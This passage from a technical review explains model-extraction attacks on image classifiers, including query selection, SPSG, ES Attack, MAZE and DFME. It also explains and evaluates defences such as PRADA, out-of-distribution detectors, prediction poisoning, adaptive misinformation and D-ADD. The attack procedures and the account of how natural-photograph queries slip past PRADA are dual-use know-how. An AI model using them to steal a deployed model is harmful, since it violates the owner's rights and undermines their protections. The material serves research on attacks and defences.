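5. They train a new substitute from scratch on all the answers so far and return to step 3, for ten rounds in total.

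Pal and colleagues compared several selection rules for step 4. The simplest is uncertainty, which picks the photographs with the highest entropy,

H = −Σ ŷ_k · ln ŷ_k,

where ŷ_k is the substitute's probability for class k. Entropy is zero when the substitute is certain and highest when it gives every class the same probability. This differs from the certainty reward in *Knockoff Nets*, which measures the victim's confidence.

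The k-centre rule picks photographs whose predictions differ from those of all the photographs already sent. For each unsent photograph x, the attacker calculates

d(x) = min over m of Σ (ŷ_k(x) − ŷ_k(x_m))²,

where the x_m are the photographs already sent and the sum runs over the classes. They pick the photograph with the largest d(x), add it to the sent ones, recalculate, and repeat until they have enough.

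A third rule, DFAL, picks the photographs closest to the substitute's decision boundary. The attacker measures the distance with DeepFool, a method for making adversarial examples, which finds a small change that turns a photograph x into an image x̂ that the substitute labels differently. The distance is α = ‖x − x̂‖², the sum of the squared pixel changes. For the two-pixel substitute in the JBDA example, the boundary is the line 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1 = 0, so the image (0.5, 0.3) has α = 0.4²/(4² + 2²) = 0.008. A DFAL attacker sends the victim the original photograph, whereas a JBDA attacker sends an altered one.

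DFAL may pick many similar photographs, so Pal and colleagues also combined it with k-centre. The attacker shortlists the photographs closest to the boundary, taking as many as the total number of queries in the budget, and then uses k-centre to pick from the shortlist.

### A small k-centre example

Suppose the attacker has already sent two photographs, for which the substitute predicts (0.9, 0.1, 0.0) and (0.1, 0.9, 0.0). The attacker can now send two of the four photographs below.

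| Photograph | Substitute's probabilities | Entropy | d(x) at first | d(x) after picking D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.2, 0.0) | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| C | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 1.05 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| D | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 0.64 | 1.28 | – |

The uncertainty rule picks C and B, although the substitute's predictions for them are almost the same. K-centre picks D, the only photograph that the substitute assigns to the third class, and then C. Once C is in the set, d(x) for B falls to 0.02, so adding B would help little. K-centre therefore tends to spread the queries over all the classes, provided that the substitute's predictions are roughly right.

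### The gain over random queries

The next table shows how much k-centre and the combined rule improved agreement, in percentage points, over random photographs from the same pool. The FashionMNIST results come from an earlier draft by the same team, *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), and are not in the published paper.

| Victim's task | Rule | 10,000 queries | 15,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 |
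|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | K-centre | +4.2 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| MNIST | DFAL + k-centre | +3.8 | +2.5 | +1.8 | +0.1 | +0.8 |
| FashionMNIST | K-centre | +9.0 | +9.4 | +11.9 | +7.7 | +11.3 |
| FashionMNIST | DFAL + k-centre | +11.2 | +13.8 | +13.9 | +9.1 | +11.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | K-centre | +0.5 | +2.0 | +1.6 | −0.6 | +1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | DFAL + k-centre | −2.2 | +2.2 | +2.1 | −1.1 | +1.5 |
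| GTSRB | K-centre | +3.2 | +3.3 | +4.1 | +3.7 | +2.1 |
| GTSRB | DFAL + k-centre | +3.1 | +1.8 | +4.8 | +3.3 | +2.9 |

On traffic signs, k-centre reached 83.6% agreement with 20,000 queries, about what random selection reached with 30,000. The saving was much larger on FashionMNIST, where the combined rule did better with 10,000 queries (73.5%) than random selection with 30,000 (71.6%). On CIFAR-10, the gain was at most about two points, and at some budgets these methods did worse than random selection.

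MNIST was the only dataset where the gain clearly shrank as the budget grew. Random queries already gave over 97% agreement there at 25,000 queries, which left little room for improvement. Each figure seems to come from a single run, and the results are noisy. On FashionMNIST, for example, the combined rule's agreement fell from 83.2% to 80.8% when the budget rose from 20,000 to 25,000 queries. A gain of one or two points at a single budget therefore means little, but the consistent gains on traffic signs and FashionMNIST are unlikely to be due to chance.

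Uncertainty alone was less reliable. It did worse than random selection in six of the 20 comparisons, including three of the five on CIFAR-10. DFAL alone did worse in two, both on CIFAR-10 with small budgets. Results from Wen and colleagues suggest a possible reason. In the datasets they studied, the images that contributed most to a model's accuracy tended to lie further from the decision boundary than the least useful ones, and DFAL picks images close to it. When an attacker has few queries, typical examples of each class may teach the substitute more than borderline ones. (Wen's team studied images from the victim's own task, so this may not apply to a pool of unrelated photographs.)

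All these gains were measured against victims that returned only labels, so selection can help even when each query reveals little. Full probabilities helped more than selection on two of the four tasks. With 10,000 queries and the best rule for each task, probabilities added 13.1 points of agreement on CIFAR-10 and 14.2 on traffic signs, where selection had added 0.5 and 5.0. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, probabilities added 2.8 and 8.6 points, less than the 4.2 and 11.2 from selection. Pal and colleagues did not test random queries with probabilities, so their results do not show whether selection helps more or less when the victim returns probabilities.

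The pool of images mattered even more. On CIFAR-10, 10,000 random photographs gave 63.8% agreement, while 100,000 images of random noise gave 10.6%. Shafran and colleagues also point out that research on active learning reports smaller savings than papers on model stealing.

### Another team's results

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2024) compared ActiveThief with Knockoff Nets in *Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample*, while testing their own attack. Both methods chose queries from ImageNet, and Knockoff Nets apparently did so at random. The victims included a classifier of 102 kinds of flower that the researchers had trained through Microsoft's Custom Vision service. The table shows how many points of test accuracy ActiveThief gained over Knockoff Nets.

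| Victim's task | Victim returns | 10,000 queries | 15,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Label and its probability | +3.6 | +2.4 | +1.0 | – |
| Indoor scenes | Label and its probability | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.2 | – |
| Retinal scans | All probabilities | +1.9 | +2.4 | −1.0 | – |
| Flowers | All probabilities | +2.5 | +2.1 | +2.0 | +0.7 |

Here the advantage does shrink as the budget grows, to one point or less on all four tasks at the largest budget. On indoor scenes, copies trained on ActiveThief's queries agreed with the victim slightly less often than copies trained on random queries at two of the three budgets. The gains are similar whether the victim returns all its probabilities or only the top one.

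The paper's Caltech256 results for Knockoff Nets and ActiveThief are identical to its bird results for two unrelated attacks. This is almost certainly a copying error, and the paper's other results may contain errors too.

Zhao and colleagues also compared k-centre with the adaptive strategy from *Knockoff Nets* on the bird classifier. K-centre gave 0.5 to 2.6 points more accuracy with 10,000 to 25,000 queries. An attacker who wants to select photographs therefore has little reason to prefer the adaptive strategy, especially as k-centre needs no labels for the pool.

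### Adversarial examples from natural photographs

Pal and colleagues measured transferability, unlike the papers that compared JBDA with Knockoff Nets. They made adversarial examples with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.25 and counted how many the victim mislabelled. According to *Supplementary material for ACTIVETHIEF*, JBDA had 9,600 queries for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 13,760 for traffic signs, while the attacks that used photographs had 10,000.

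| Source of queries | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| JBDA | 40.3% | 82.6% | 84.8% |
| Random photographs | 49.8% | 85.8% | 93.4% |
| Photographs picked by k-centre | 47.8% | 85.3% | 93.5% |
| Photographs picked by DFAL | 59.6% | 84.3% | 93.8% |
| Photographs picked by DFAL + k-centre | 53.1% | 84.3% | 93.3% |

Random photographs did better than JBDA on all three tasks, even though JBDA started with real images from the victim's task. This weakens the case for using JBDA to prepare adversarial examples. But the comparison used only the plain version of JBDA and only adversarial examples meant to cause any misclassification rather than a particular one. The improved versions by Juuti and colleagues might do better, especially on targeted examples. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is also large enough to fool many colour-image classifiers regardless of which substitute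 is used, so the CIFAR-10 and GTSRB figures may be a poor measure of the copies' quality.

Selecting the photographs improved transferability substantially only on MNIST, where DFAL added almost ten points. On the other two tasks, it changed the result by 1.5 points or less.

### Several substitutes and unsent photographs

A single substitute can be confidently wrong about some photographs, and the uncertainty rule then skips the ones that would correct it. *Army of Thieves* (2023) instead selects queries with an ensemble, a group of models used together. Suppose one substitute gives a photograph a 95% probability of being a cat and another gives it a 95% probability of being a dog. Each prediction has low entropy, but their average is close to 50% for each class, so the photograph now counts as uncertain. This method takes more computing time but no more queries.

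SwiftThief (2024) also trains the substitute on photographs the attacker never sends. It uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to produce similar features for two altered versions of the same photograph and different features for different photographs. This needs no labels, so the substitute can learn from the whole pool while the victim labels only a small part of it. For its queries, SwiftThief favours photographs likely to belong to classes the victim has rarely returned.

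A method like this can beat ActiveThief without choosing better queries, because the extra training may account for the whole improvement. To measure the effect of selection, researchers would have to use the same contrastive training on a substitute built from random queries. The same applies to the 2025 attack on medical classifiers, which also trains its substitute on images it never sent to the target.

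### Learning more from each photograph

Zhao and colleagues designed SPSG (superpixel sample gradient) for an attacker with few suitable photographs. The attack sends altered versions of each photograph to find which parts affect the victim's answer, and trains the substitute to respond to the same parts.

The direct way to do this is to brighten one pixel at a time and record how the answer changes. But a colour photograph of 224×224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so this would take more than 150,000 queries per photograph. SPSG instead changes whole superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour and texture. The attack has four steps:

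1. The attacker divides the photograph x into J superpixels with a standard segmentation program.
2. They send the original photograph. Then, for each superpixel and each of the three colour channels, they raise the brightness by a tiny amount ε and send the altered version. The gradient for superpixel j in channel c is g = (f(x + εE) − f(x))/ε, where E is 1 for the pixels in that patch and channel and 0 elsewhere, and f measures the victim's answer. This takes 1 + 3J queries.
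3. They remove the weaker gradients, which are mostly noise. In each channel, a gradient stays only if it is more than half as large as the largest one with the same sign. The attacker then divides the remaining gradients by that largest value. Positive gradients of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, for example, become 1, 0.63 and 0.
4. They train the substitute to match the victim's answers to the original photograph and to the altered versions that passed step 3. They also calculate the substitute's own gradients, average them over each superpixel, and train it to make these averages point in the same direction as the victim's gradients.

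It is unclear how many queries this takes. The main results list about 132,000 queries for 10,000 photographs, or 13 per photograph, which would mean only four superpixels in each. A separate table gives an average of 137 queries per photograph, or about 45 superpixels. The larger number better fits the paper's description, in which getting one photograph's gradients takes around a hundred queries. If that number is right, 10,000 photographs would take about 1.4 million queries.

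Even at the lower count, SPSG uses fewer photographs but more queries than random selection. On the bird classifier, when the victim returned the label and its probability, SPSG reached 25.4% accuracy with 10,000 photographs and 132,000 queries, while random selection reached 25.9% with 20,000 photographs and 20,000 queries. On flowers, SPSG reached 62.5% with 10,000 photographs, while random selection reached 62.1% with 15,000 photographs and 15,000 queries. An attacker who can download ImageNet would do better to send more photographs than to use SPSG.

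InverseNet and Black-Box Dissector also send several queries per photograph, and Zhao and colleagues gave them slightly more queries than SPSG, so they allow a fairer comparison. SPSG beat InverseNet, the stronger of the two in most tests, by 1.1 to 1.2 points on retinal scans and by 1.4 to 3.7 points on birds with the reduced output. SPSG therefore seems to be a modest improvement for an attacker with few photographs and plenty of queries, as might happen with medical images. The experiments do not test this case directly, because SPSG's photographs also came from ImageNet.

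How the attacker divides the photograph greatly affects both accuracy and the number of queries. With full probabilities, SPSG's usual segmentation gave 55.5% accuracy on birds. A finer one gave 59.3% but took 14 times as many queries. Plain squares, which ignore the edges of objects, took even more queries and gave only 19.1%.

Selecting photographs adds little to SPSG. When Zhao and colleagues picked photographs with k-centre instead of at random, accuracy on birds rose by 1.0 to 1.3 points, but agreement with the victim fell by 1.4 to 4.5 points. They describe selection as an improvement, though it improved only accuracy.

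SPSG may also be harder to use against a real service than the results suggest. It changes the image by an amount of size 0.00001. If pixels run from 0 to 1, this is about 1/400 of the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, so saving the photograph in such a file would erase the change. Rounding the victim's probabilities would also hide most of the tiny differences the attacker has to measure. Zhao and colleagues report good results against the model on Microsoft's service, but do not explain how they avoided these problems.

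### Making images without a pool

The remaining attacks use no real images. *ES Attack* (Yuan, Ding and colleagues, 2020) starts with random noise and alternates between two steps. In the E-step, the attacker sends the current images to the victim and trains the substitute on the outputs. In the S-step, the attacker uses the substitute to make better images.

Yuan and colleagues tested two ways of making the images. In OPT-SYN, the attacker draws a random probability vector y, such as (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), then starts with an image of noise and adjusts its pixels in 30 small steps to bring the substitute's prediction close to y, as measured by cross-entropy. In DNN-SYN, the attacker trains a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images, to make images that the substitute confidently assigns to a given class. Like JBDA, both methods use only the substitute's gradients, which the attacker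 can calculate exactly.

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Noise | Images from another public dataset | DNN-SYN | OPT-SYN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 72.2% | 99.0% | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 95.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 95.4% | 50.7% | 74.8% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91.1% | 11.7% | 48.7% | 33.4% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 91.9% | 14.5% | 38.6% | 12.7% | 80.8% |

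OPT-SYN made good copies of all the victims, although a person can't recognise anything in its images. DNN-SYN failed on CIFAR-10, probably because its generator kept making nearly identical images, a problem called mode collapse. With changes limited to 8/255, more than 98% of the adversarial examples made with the SVHN copies and at least 93% of those made with the CIFAR-10 copies fooled the victims.

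On average, OPT-SYN's accuracy was 45% higher than the better result from noise or public images. But the public images were a weak baseline. They gave 39% to 49% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while Knockoff Nets reached roughly 80% in other studies with CIFAR-100 as the pool. On MNIST, where the public images were a good match, they beat OPT-SYN by seven points.

The attack also needs about 120 million queries each for MNIST, KMNIST and SVHN, and 750 million for CIFAR-10. Yuan and colleagues put the cost at $30,000 and $187,500 respectively, and argue that this is cheaper than hiring experts and collecting data. But Shafran and colleagues estimated that labelling all of CIFAR-10 commercially would cost at most $2,400. The query counts may be too high. The first five rounds on MNIST produced 300,000 images, so all 200 rounds would produce 12 million. The figure of 120 million seems to count each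 of the ten training passes per round as new queries.

When the victim returned only its highest probability, OPT-SYN's accuracy fell by 11 points on CIFAR-10 and by 4 points on SVHN, and rose slightly on the two handwritten-character datasets.

### Training a generator to find disagreements

OPT-SYN makes images that suit the substitute, but the substitute may already classify them just as the victim does, in which case it learns nothing from the answers. MAZE, the attack by Kariyappa and colleagues, and DFME, from *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Maini and colleagues, 2021), instead train a generator to make images on which the victim and the substitute disagree. Let G(z) be the image that the generator makes from random numbers z, V the victim, S the substitute and D a measure of the difference between their answers. The attacker alternately trains the substitute to make

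D(V(G(z)), S(G(z)))

smaller and the generator to make it larger. As the substitute learns to copy the victim on one kind of image, the generator has to move on to another.

To improve the generator, the attacker has to know how D would change if each pixel got slightly brighter. This depends on the victim's gradients as well as the substitute's, and the attacker can't calculate the victim's. They estimate the combined effect from extra queries. They pick a random direction u in the space of images, move the image x a small distance ε along it, and compare the disagreement before and after. With d pixel values and m random directions of length 1, the estimate is

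ĝ = (d/m) · Σ [(D(x + εu_i) − D(x))/ε] · u_i.

Suppose an image has two pixels and the true gradient, which the attacker doesn't know, is (3, 1). The disagreement at x is 0.500, and ε is 0.01.

| Direction | New disagreement | Slope | Slope × direction × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.526 | 2.6 | (3.12, 4.16) |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0.518 | 1.8 | (2.88, −2.16) |

Each estimate alone is badly wrong for the second pixel, but their average is exactly (3, 1). Computing this average took three queries, one for the original image and one for each direction. An equally complete estimate for a 32×32 colour image would take 3,073. The attacker therefore uses far fewer directions and accepts a noisy estimate, so the generator needs many more training steps.

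This is one reason why these attacks take millions of queries. The generator also starts with no information about what pictures look like, whereas the photographs in a pool already have realistic edges, textures and objects. Because the images have to suit the current substitute, the attacker must make new ones as the substitute improves. Zhao and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants to train another substitute has to query the victim again. With photographs, the attacker can reuse the stored answers.

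The gradient estimates also require the victim to return probabilities. If it returns only a label, a tiny change to the image nearly always leaves the label the same, so the attacker learns nothing about the victim's gradient. An attack designed for label-only victims has to train its generator another way. ES Attack, for example, uses the substitute's gradients.

### Thousands of photographs or millions of generated images

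*Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Khaled, Dhaouadi and colleagues, 2023) tested MAZE, DFME and Knockoff Nets against the same undefended victims. Knockoff Nets made the most accurate copies of most of the victims, although it used 50,000 random photographs while MAZE and DFME had 20 million queries each. For the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers, its photographs closely resembled the images in those datasets, but it attacked the traffic-sign and house-number classifiers with CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles.

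Larger images make generation harder. Zhao and colleagues found that DFME took 4.1 million queries to copy the bird classifier and 4.7 million to copy the indoor-scene classifier, and training collapsed in two of ten runs on each. Of the five generator-based attacks they tested, the one that used the fewest queries still took 1.6 to 1.8 million. They also tried guiding DFME's generator with 10,000 related photographs, which an attacker could instead send directly as queries. With this guidance, DFME needed 1.3 to 1.5 million queries and collapsed in one run out of ten.

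These experiments compare generated images with photographs. They do not measure the value of selection, since an attack without a pool of images has no random selection to compare with. On present evidence, photographs give the attacker far more per query. Oliynyk and colleagues found the same pattern across the literature. Attacks with real images mostly use no more than one query per image in the victim's training set, while attacks that use millions of generated images need at least 100 per image. Some attacks that their review classes as data-free rely on generators already trained on real pictures.

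Generated images make more sense when queries are free, such as when the victim runs on a device the attacker owns. Khaled and colleagues measured about 0.1 milliseconds per query for small classifiers on a graphics processor. At that speed, even the 750 million queries for CIFAR-10 would take less than a day.

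## What do the queries reveal to the model's owner?

The owner of a victim model can see every image that a customer sends, and the two classic attacks produce different query patterns. A JBDA attacker sends groups of nearly identical images, while a Knockoff Nets attacker sends varied photographs, most of which have nothing to do with the victim's task. A customer who keeps sending pictures of kitchens to a bird classifier is probably not an ordinary user.

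An owner can look for signs of an attack in the queries, alter the model's answers, or try to prove later that someone else's model is a copy. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), a benchmark for language models, divides defences in much the same way. The detectors it tests still include PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues designed for image classifiers in 2018.

### Distances between queries

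PRADA measures the distances between each customer's queries, rather than judging single images, because JBDA produces unusual distances. One step changes each of an image's d pixel values by λ, so the new image lies at a distance of λ√d from the one it came from. For MNIST with λ = 0.1, that is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, or somewhat less where clipping cancels part of the step. The distances in a JBDA attack therefore cluster around a few values. Juuti and colleagues expect the distances between ordinary queries to be closer to a normal distribution (a bell curve), like those between random points in a cube.

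The detector keeps separate records for each customer and handles a new image as follows:

1. The victim classifies the image, say as a 7. If it is the customer's first 7, the detector stores it and waits for the next image.
2. Otherwise, the detector calculates the distance to the nearest stored 7 and adds it to a list of the customer's distances.
3. It stores the new image only if this distance is above a cut-off, roughly the average for the stored 7s minus one standard deviation. This keeps near-duplicates out of the store.
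4. Once the list has more than 100 distances, the detector drops any that are more than three standard deviations from the average and tests whether the rest fit a normal distribution.
5. It raises an alarm if the fit is worse than a threshold δ, which the owner sets.

The test in step 4 is the Shapiro–Wilk test, which calculates

W = (Σ a_i · x_(i))² / Σ (x_i − x̄)²,

where x_(i) is the i-th smallest distance, x̄ is the average and the a_i are constants derived from the normal distribution. W is close to 1 for a good fit and lower for a poor one. For five distances, the constants are −0.665, −0.241, 0, 0.241 and 0.665. Distances of 6, 7, 7.5, 8 and 9 give W = 0.999, while four distances of 2.8 and one of 7.5 give W = 0.55.

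Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on the original JBDA and on their own improved attacks. The table shows how many queries each attacker had sent when PRADA detected the attack.

| Victim | Threshold δ | False alarms | Original JBDA | Random targets | Random colour changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.96 | 0.0% | 120 | 130 | – |
| GTSRB | 0.87 | 0.0% | 430 | missed | 550 |
| GTSRB | 0.90 | 0.6% | 430 | missed | 480 |
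| GTSRB | 0.94 | 0.1% | 430 | 440 | 440 |

Most alarms came almost as soon as the synthetic queries started, but by then the attackers already had the model's answers for their seeds, which were 100 real digits or 430 real traffic signs. Those answers alone can be enough for a fairly good copy on MNIST, so an alarm at query 120 comes too late to prevent one. An early alarm prevents much more on traffic signs, where the seeds alone gave a much poorer copy.

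To measure false alarms, Juuti and colleagues simulated customers who each sent 6,000 ordinary images. They split each customer's images into 120 groups of 50 and counted the groups that set off an alarm. At a rate of 0.6%, each customer would set off about 0.7 false alarms on average.

The 0.1% in the last row also excludes customers such as a car that photographs the same sign 30 times as it approaches. These pictures resemble each other, as JBDA's do, and caused many false alarms at δ = 0.94. The threshold that catches every attack in the table may therefore be unusable for a company that sells sign recognition to carmakers. PRADA also has to store images for every customer, which took about 1 to 30 megabytes per customer in these tests.

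### Why PRADA misses natural photographs

Juuti and colleagues designed PRADA to detect attackers who have few real images and must generate the rest. A Knockoff Nets attack uses separate photographs rather than altered copies of one another, so the distances between them look much like those between an honest customer's images.

Mei and colleagues tested this with natural images from a dataset other than the victim's, such as clothing sent to a digit classifier. They set PRADA's threshold to accept 95% of legitimate queries, then measured how many of the attacker's queries it accepted. It accepted 96% for the MNIST victim, 95% for FashionMNIST, 96% for CIFAR-10 and 70% for CIFAR-100. PRADA did well only for a classifier of 17 kinds of flower, where it accepted 18% of the attacker's photographs of indoor scenes.

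### Images that do not fit the task

An owner can instead catch Knockoff Nets by checking whether each image belongs to the victim's task. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli and colleagues placed a second classifier in front of the victim to do this. They took a ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet, kept its weights fixed, and replaced its last layer with a logistic regression that labels each image on-task or off-task. They trained this layer with the victim's own training images as on-task examples and 90,000 random ImageNet photographs as off-task ones, which takes minutes on an ordinary processor.

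They tested it on the victims' test images, which stood in for honest customers' queries, and on 10,000 other ImageNet photographs, which stood in for the attacker's. The last column gives results for a simpler method, which needs no second network and flags any image for which the victim's highest probability is low.

| Victim's task | Attack images caught | Legitimate images passed | Caught by low confidence, with 95% of legitimate images passed |
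|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 99% | 99% | 77% |
| Retinal scans (Diabetic5) | 99% | 99% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 96% | 33% |
| Birds (CUBS200) | 93% | 93% | 39% |
| Everyday objects (Caltech256) | 63% | 56% | 13% |

The detector is nearly useless for everyday objects because it would reject 44% of legitimate images. The results were almost the same when the attacker's queries were OpenImages photographs, even though the detector was not trained on that collection.

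The difference comes from how much the victim's images overlap with the attacker's pool. No ImageNet photograph looks like a retinal scan, so a simple boundary separates the two. Caltech256 and ImageNet share many classes, so a photograph of a teapot could come from either, and no detector can identify the sender from the picture alone. The bird dataset falls in between because bird photographs make up a small part of ImageNet.

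If attacks are rare, even a detector that is right 93% of the time will flag mostly legitimate images. Suppose that one in 100 queries to the bird classifier comes from an attacker. Out of 10,000 queries, the detector would flag 93 of the attacker's 100 images and 693 of the 9,900 legitimate ones, so a single flag is weak evidence of an attack. The owner would get much stronger evidence by counting flags for each account, because about 7% of an honest customer's images would be flagged, compared with 93% of an attacker's.

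This assumes that honest customers send images like those in the test set. Real customers may send blurred phone pictures, drawings or the wrong file. Benchmark datasets are also unusually easy to recognise. For instance, CIFAR-10's small pictures had to be enlarged for this experiment, and the detector may have learned to recognise the resulting blur as well as the subject.

More fundamentally, neither PRADA nor the on-task detector can separate an attacker from a customer if both send the same kind of images. Atli and colleagues consider this limit inherent in any method that looks for out-of-distribution queries. The limit is serious because attackers get the best copies by querying with images like the victim's training data. In *MISLEADER*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that detectors can rely less and less on attackers sending out-of-distribution queries, since companies now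 train models on broad public data that attackers can obtain too.

### Prediction poisoning

An owner who can't identify attackers can make every answer less useful for training a substitute. Prediction poisoning, by Orekondy and colleagues, changes the probabilities the victim model returns so that training on them updates the attacker's substitute in the wrong direction.

A network learns by moving its weights along a gradient, and the victim's answer determines which way the gradient points. For each query, the defence calculates this direction for the true answer y and for each extreme answer that gives one class a probability of 1. It picks the extreme answer y* whose direction differs most from the true one and mixes the two:

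ỹ = (1 − α)·y + α·y*.

The owner limits the total change in the probabilities, which limits α. The owner doesn't have the attacker's network, so the defence uses the gradients of a stand-in network with random weights.

Suppose the true answer is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the most misleading extreme is (0, 0, 1). With α = 0.3, the customer receives (0.49, 0.14, 0.37). The first class still has the highest probability, so an honest customer who wants only the label still gets the correct one. Above α = 0.375, the third class has the highest probability and the label is wrong.

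On MNIST, the defence lowered the Knockoff copy's accuracy from 99.1% to 69.8% and that of the copy made with the three-class version of JBDA from 87.3% to 35.7%. The victim's accuracy fell by less than one point. On birds, the defence lowered the Knockoff copy's accuracy from 65.1% to 41.9% and the victim's by about two points.

The victim model's accuracy understates the harm to honest customers because it counts only the top label. The defence had to change the probabilities by a total of 0.95, out of a possible 2, to push the MNIST copy's accuracy below 80%. Changes that large could badly mislead a clinic that uses the probabilities to decide which scans a doctor should see first, even if every label is right. The defence is also slow because it needs a separate gradient calculation for each class. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) replaces the search for the misleading answer with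 a provably optimal algorithm, which disturbs the attacker's gradients more.

### Adaptive misinformation

Kariyappa and Qureshi change only the answers to suspicious queries. Their defence, adaptive misinformation, treats a query as suspicious if the victim's highest probability, y_max, is below a threshold τ. It mixes the victim's answer with that of a second network, which they train to be wrong. The share of the wrong answer is

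α = 1/(1 + e^(1000·(y_max − τ))).

Because of the factor of 1,000, the output switches almost completely from the true answer to the wrong one within a narrow range around τ. With τ = 0.80, the true answer has a weight of 99.995% when y_max = 0.81, and the wrong answer has that weight when y_max = 0.79.

An ordinary classifier's low confidence on a query is a poor sign of an attack, as the last column of the detector table shows. Kariyappa and Qureshi therefore also train the victim to give every class the same probability on unrelated images. A CIFAR-10 victim trained this way tended to be less confident on both Knockoff Nets and JBDA queries than on ordinary test images.

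Adaptive misinformation reduced the accuracy of a Knockoff Nets copy of the flower classifier to 14.3%, compared with 63.6% for prediction poisoning. Both defences also lowered the victim's own accuracy substantially, from 98.2% to about 91%. Kariyappa and Qureshi also report settings that lower the victim's accuracy by less than half a percentage point and the copy's by up to 40%.

Among honest customers, adaptive misinformation does the most harm to those who submit unusual images. It gives a few customers deliberately wrong answers and leaves most unaffected, whereas prediction poisoning slightly distorts everyone's answers.

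### The same defences against both attacks

Guo and colleagues tested both defences on the same victims, with settings that lowered the victim's accuracy by at most 0.4 points on three tasks and by 1.2 to 1.6 points on CIFAR-100. The table shows how many points the copy's accuracy changed when the attacker received probabilities.

| Victim's task | Knockoff Nets, prediction poisoning | Knockoff Nets, adaptive misinformation | JBDA, prediction poisoning | JBDA, adaptive misinformation |
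|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | −0.1 | −0.8 | −11.3 | +8.2 |
| FashionMNIST | −2.7 | −50.8 | −13.4 | −3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | −9.2 | −4.2 | −7.5 | −1.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | −13.5 | −26.8 | −2.4 | −0.5 |

Adaptive misinformation works best when the attacker's images are easy to recognise as unrelated. It lowered the copy's accuracy by 51 points when the attacker sent the FashionMNIST victim handwritten characters, which look nothing like clothing, but by less than one point when the attacker sent the MNIST victim letters, which look a lot like digits.

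The defence did little against JBDA, and the MNIST copy even improved. Guo and colleagues explain that JBDA's queries start from the victim's own training images and stay close to them. That explanation seems to conflict with the low confidence that Kariyappa and Qureshi measured for JBDA's queries, but the two teams trained their victims differently and may have used different thresholds.

Prediction poisoning needs no such distinction and did better than adaptive misinformation against JBDA on all four tasks. The small change on CIFAR-100 means little, since that copy was useless even without a defence. But prediction poisoning rarely changes the top label, so when the attacker trained on labels alone, the defence lowered the accuracy of the JBDA copies by at most 1.3 points.

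The effect of prediction poisoning on Knockoff Nets also depends heavily on how much distortion the owner accepts. On MNIST, Guo and colleagues chose a setting that did not lower the victim's accuracy, and the copy's accuracy fell by 0.1 points. Orekondy and colleagues used a setting that lowered the victim's accuracy by almost a point and the copy's by 29 points.

Guo's team proposed a third approach, which trains the victim model itself to give uninformative answers to unrelated images. It adds no work at query time, while the defences they compared it with took 2 to 25 times as long to answer. Against Knockoff Nets on CIFAR-100, it cut the copy's accuracy from 50.9% to 9.7% when the attacker received probabilities. The attacker did better against this defence with labels only, as the copy's accuracy fell just five points, to 22.0%.

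### D-ADD

D-ADD, the 2025 defence by Mei and colleagues, analyses a customer's queries together, as PRADA does, and compares them with the victim's training data, as the on-task detector does. The owner can add it to a finished model without retraining.

For every account, D-ADD keeps the features of the latest 16 or 32 images, as calculated by the victim's own network. It groups them by predicted class and compares each group's average and spread with those of the training images in that class. For a single feature, the distance between the two is

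(μ_train − μ_query)² + (σ_train − σ_query)²,

where μ is the average and σ the standard deviation. If the training images have an average of 5 and a spread of 1, a customer's images with 4.8 and 1.1 score 0.05, while images with 3 and 2 score 5. D-ADD uses the version of this formula for many features at once, weights each class by its share of the recent queries and adds up the results. If the total is above a threshold, the customer gets a random answer.

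| Victim's task | Knockoff copy, no defence | Knockoff copy, D-ADD | Guessing | Victim's loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.2% | 10.2% | 10% | 0.28 |
| FashionMNIST | 48.7% | 10.0% | 10% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.1% | 12.4% | 10% | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.3% | 3.2% | 1% | 0.37 |
| Flowers | 82.4% | 6.9% | 6% | 0 |

D-ADD makes the copies worthless, and no other defence in the comparison was nearly as effective. It also adds less than five milliseconds per query. Mei and colleagues put the victim's loss at under 0.1% in the worst case, but their own figures for MNIST and CIFAR-100 are higher.

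The D-ADD paper does not test JBDA, on the grounds that it makes inaccurate copies. D-ADD's effect on JBDA is hard to predict. JBDA's images start close to the training data, which should make them harder to detect, but many altered versions of a few pictures may have an unusual distribution, which could expose them.

The small losses in the table apply to customers whose images come from the same dataset as the victim's training images. Mei and colleagues also tested customers who sent the MNIST victim digits from another collection, or sent the CIFAR-10 victim similar objects from another dataset. With the threshold set to accept 95% of these customers' queries, the detector accepted only 2% to 6% of the attacker's. The 5% of honest queries it rejected would get random answers, which could be dangerous in medicine or driving.

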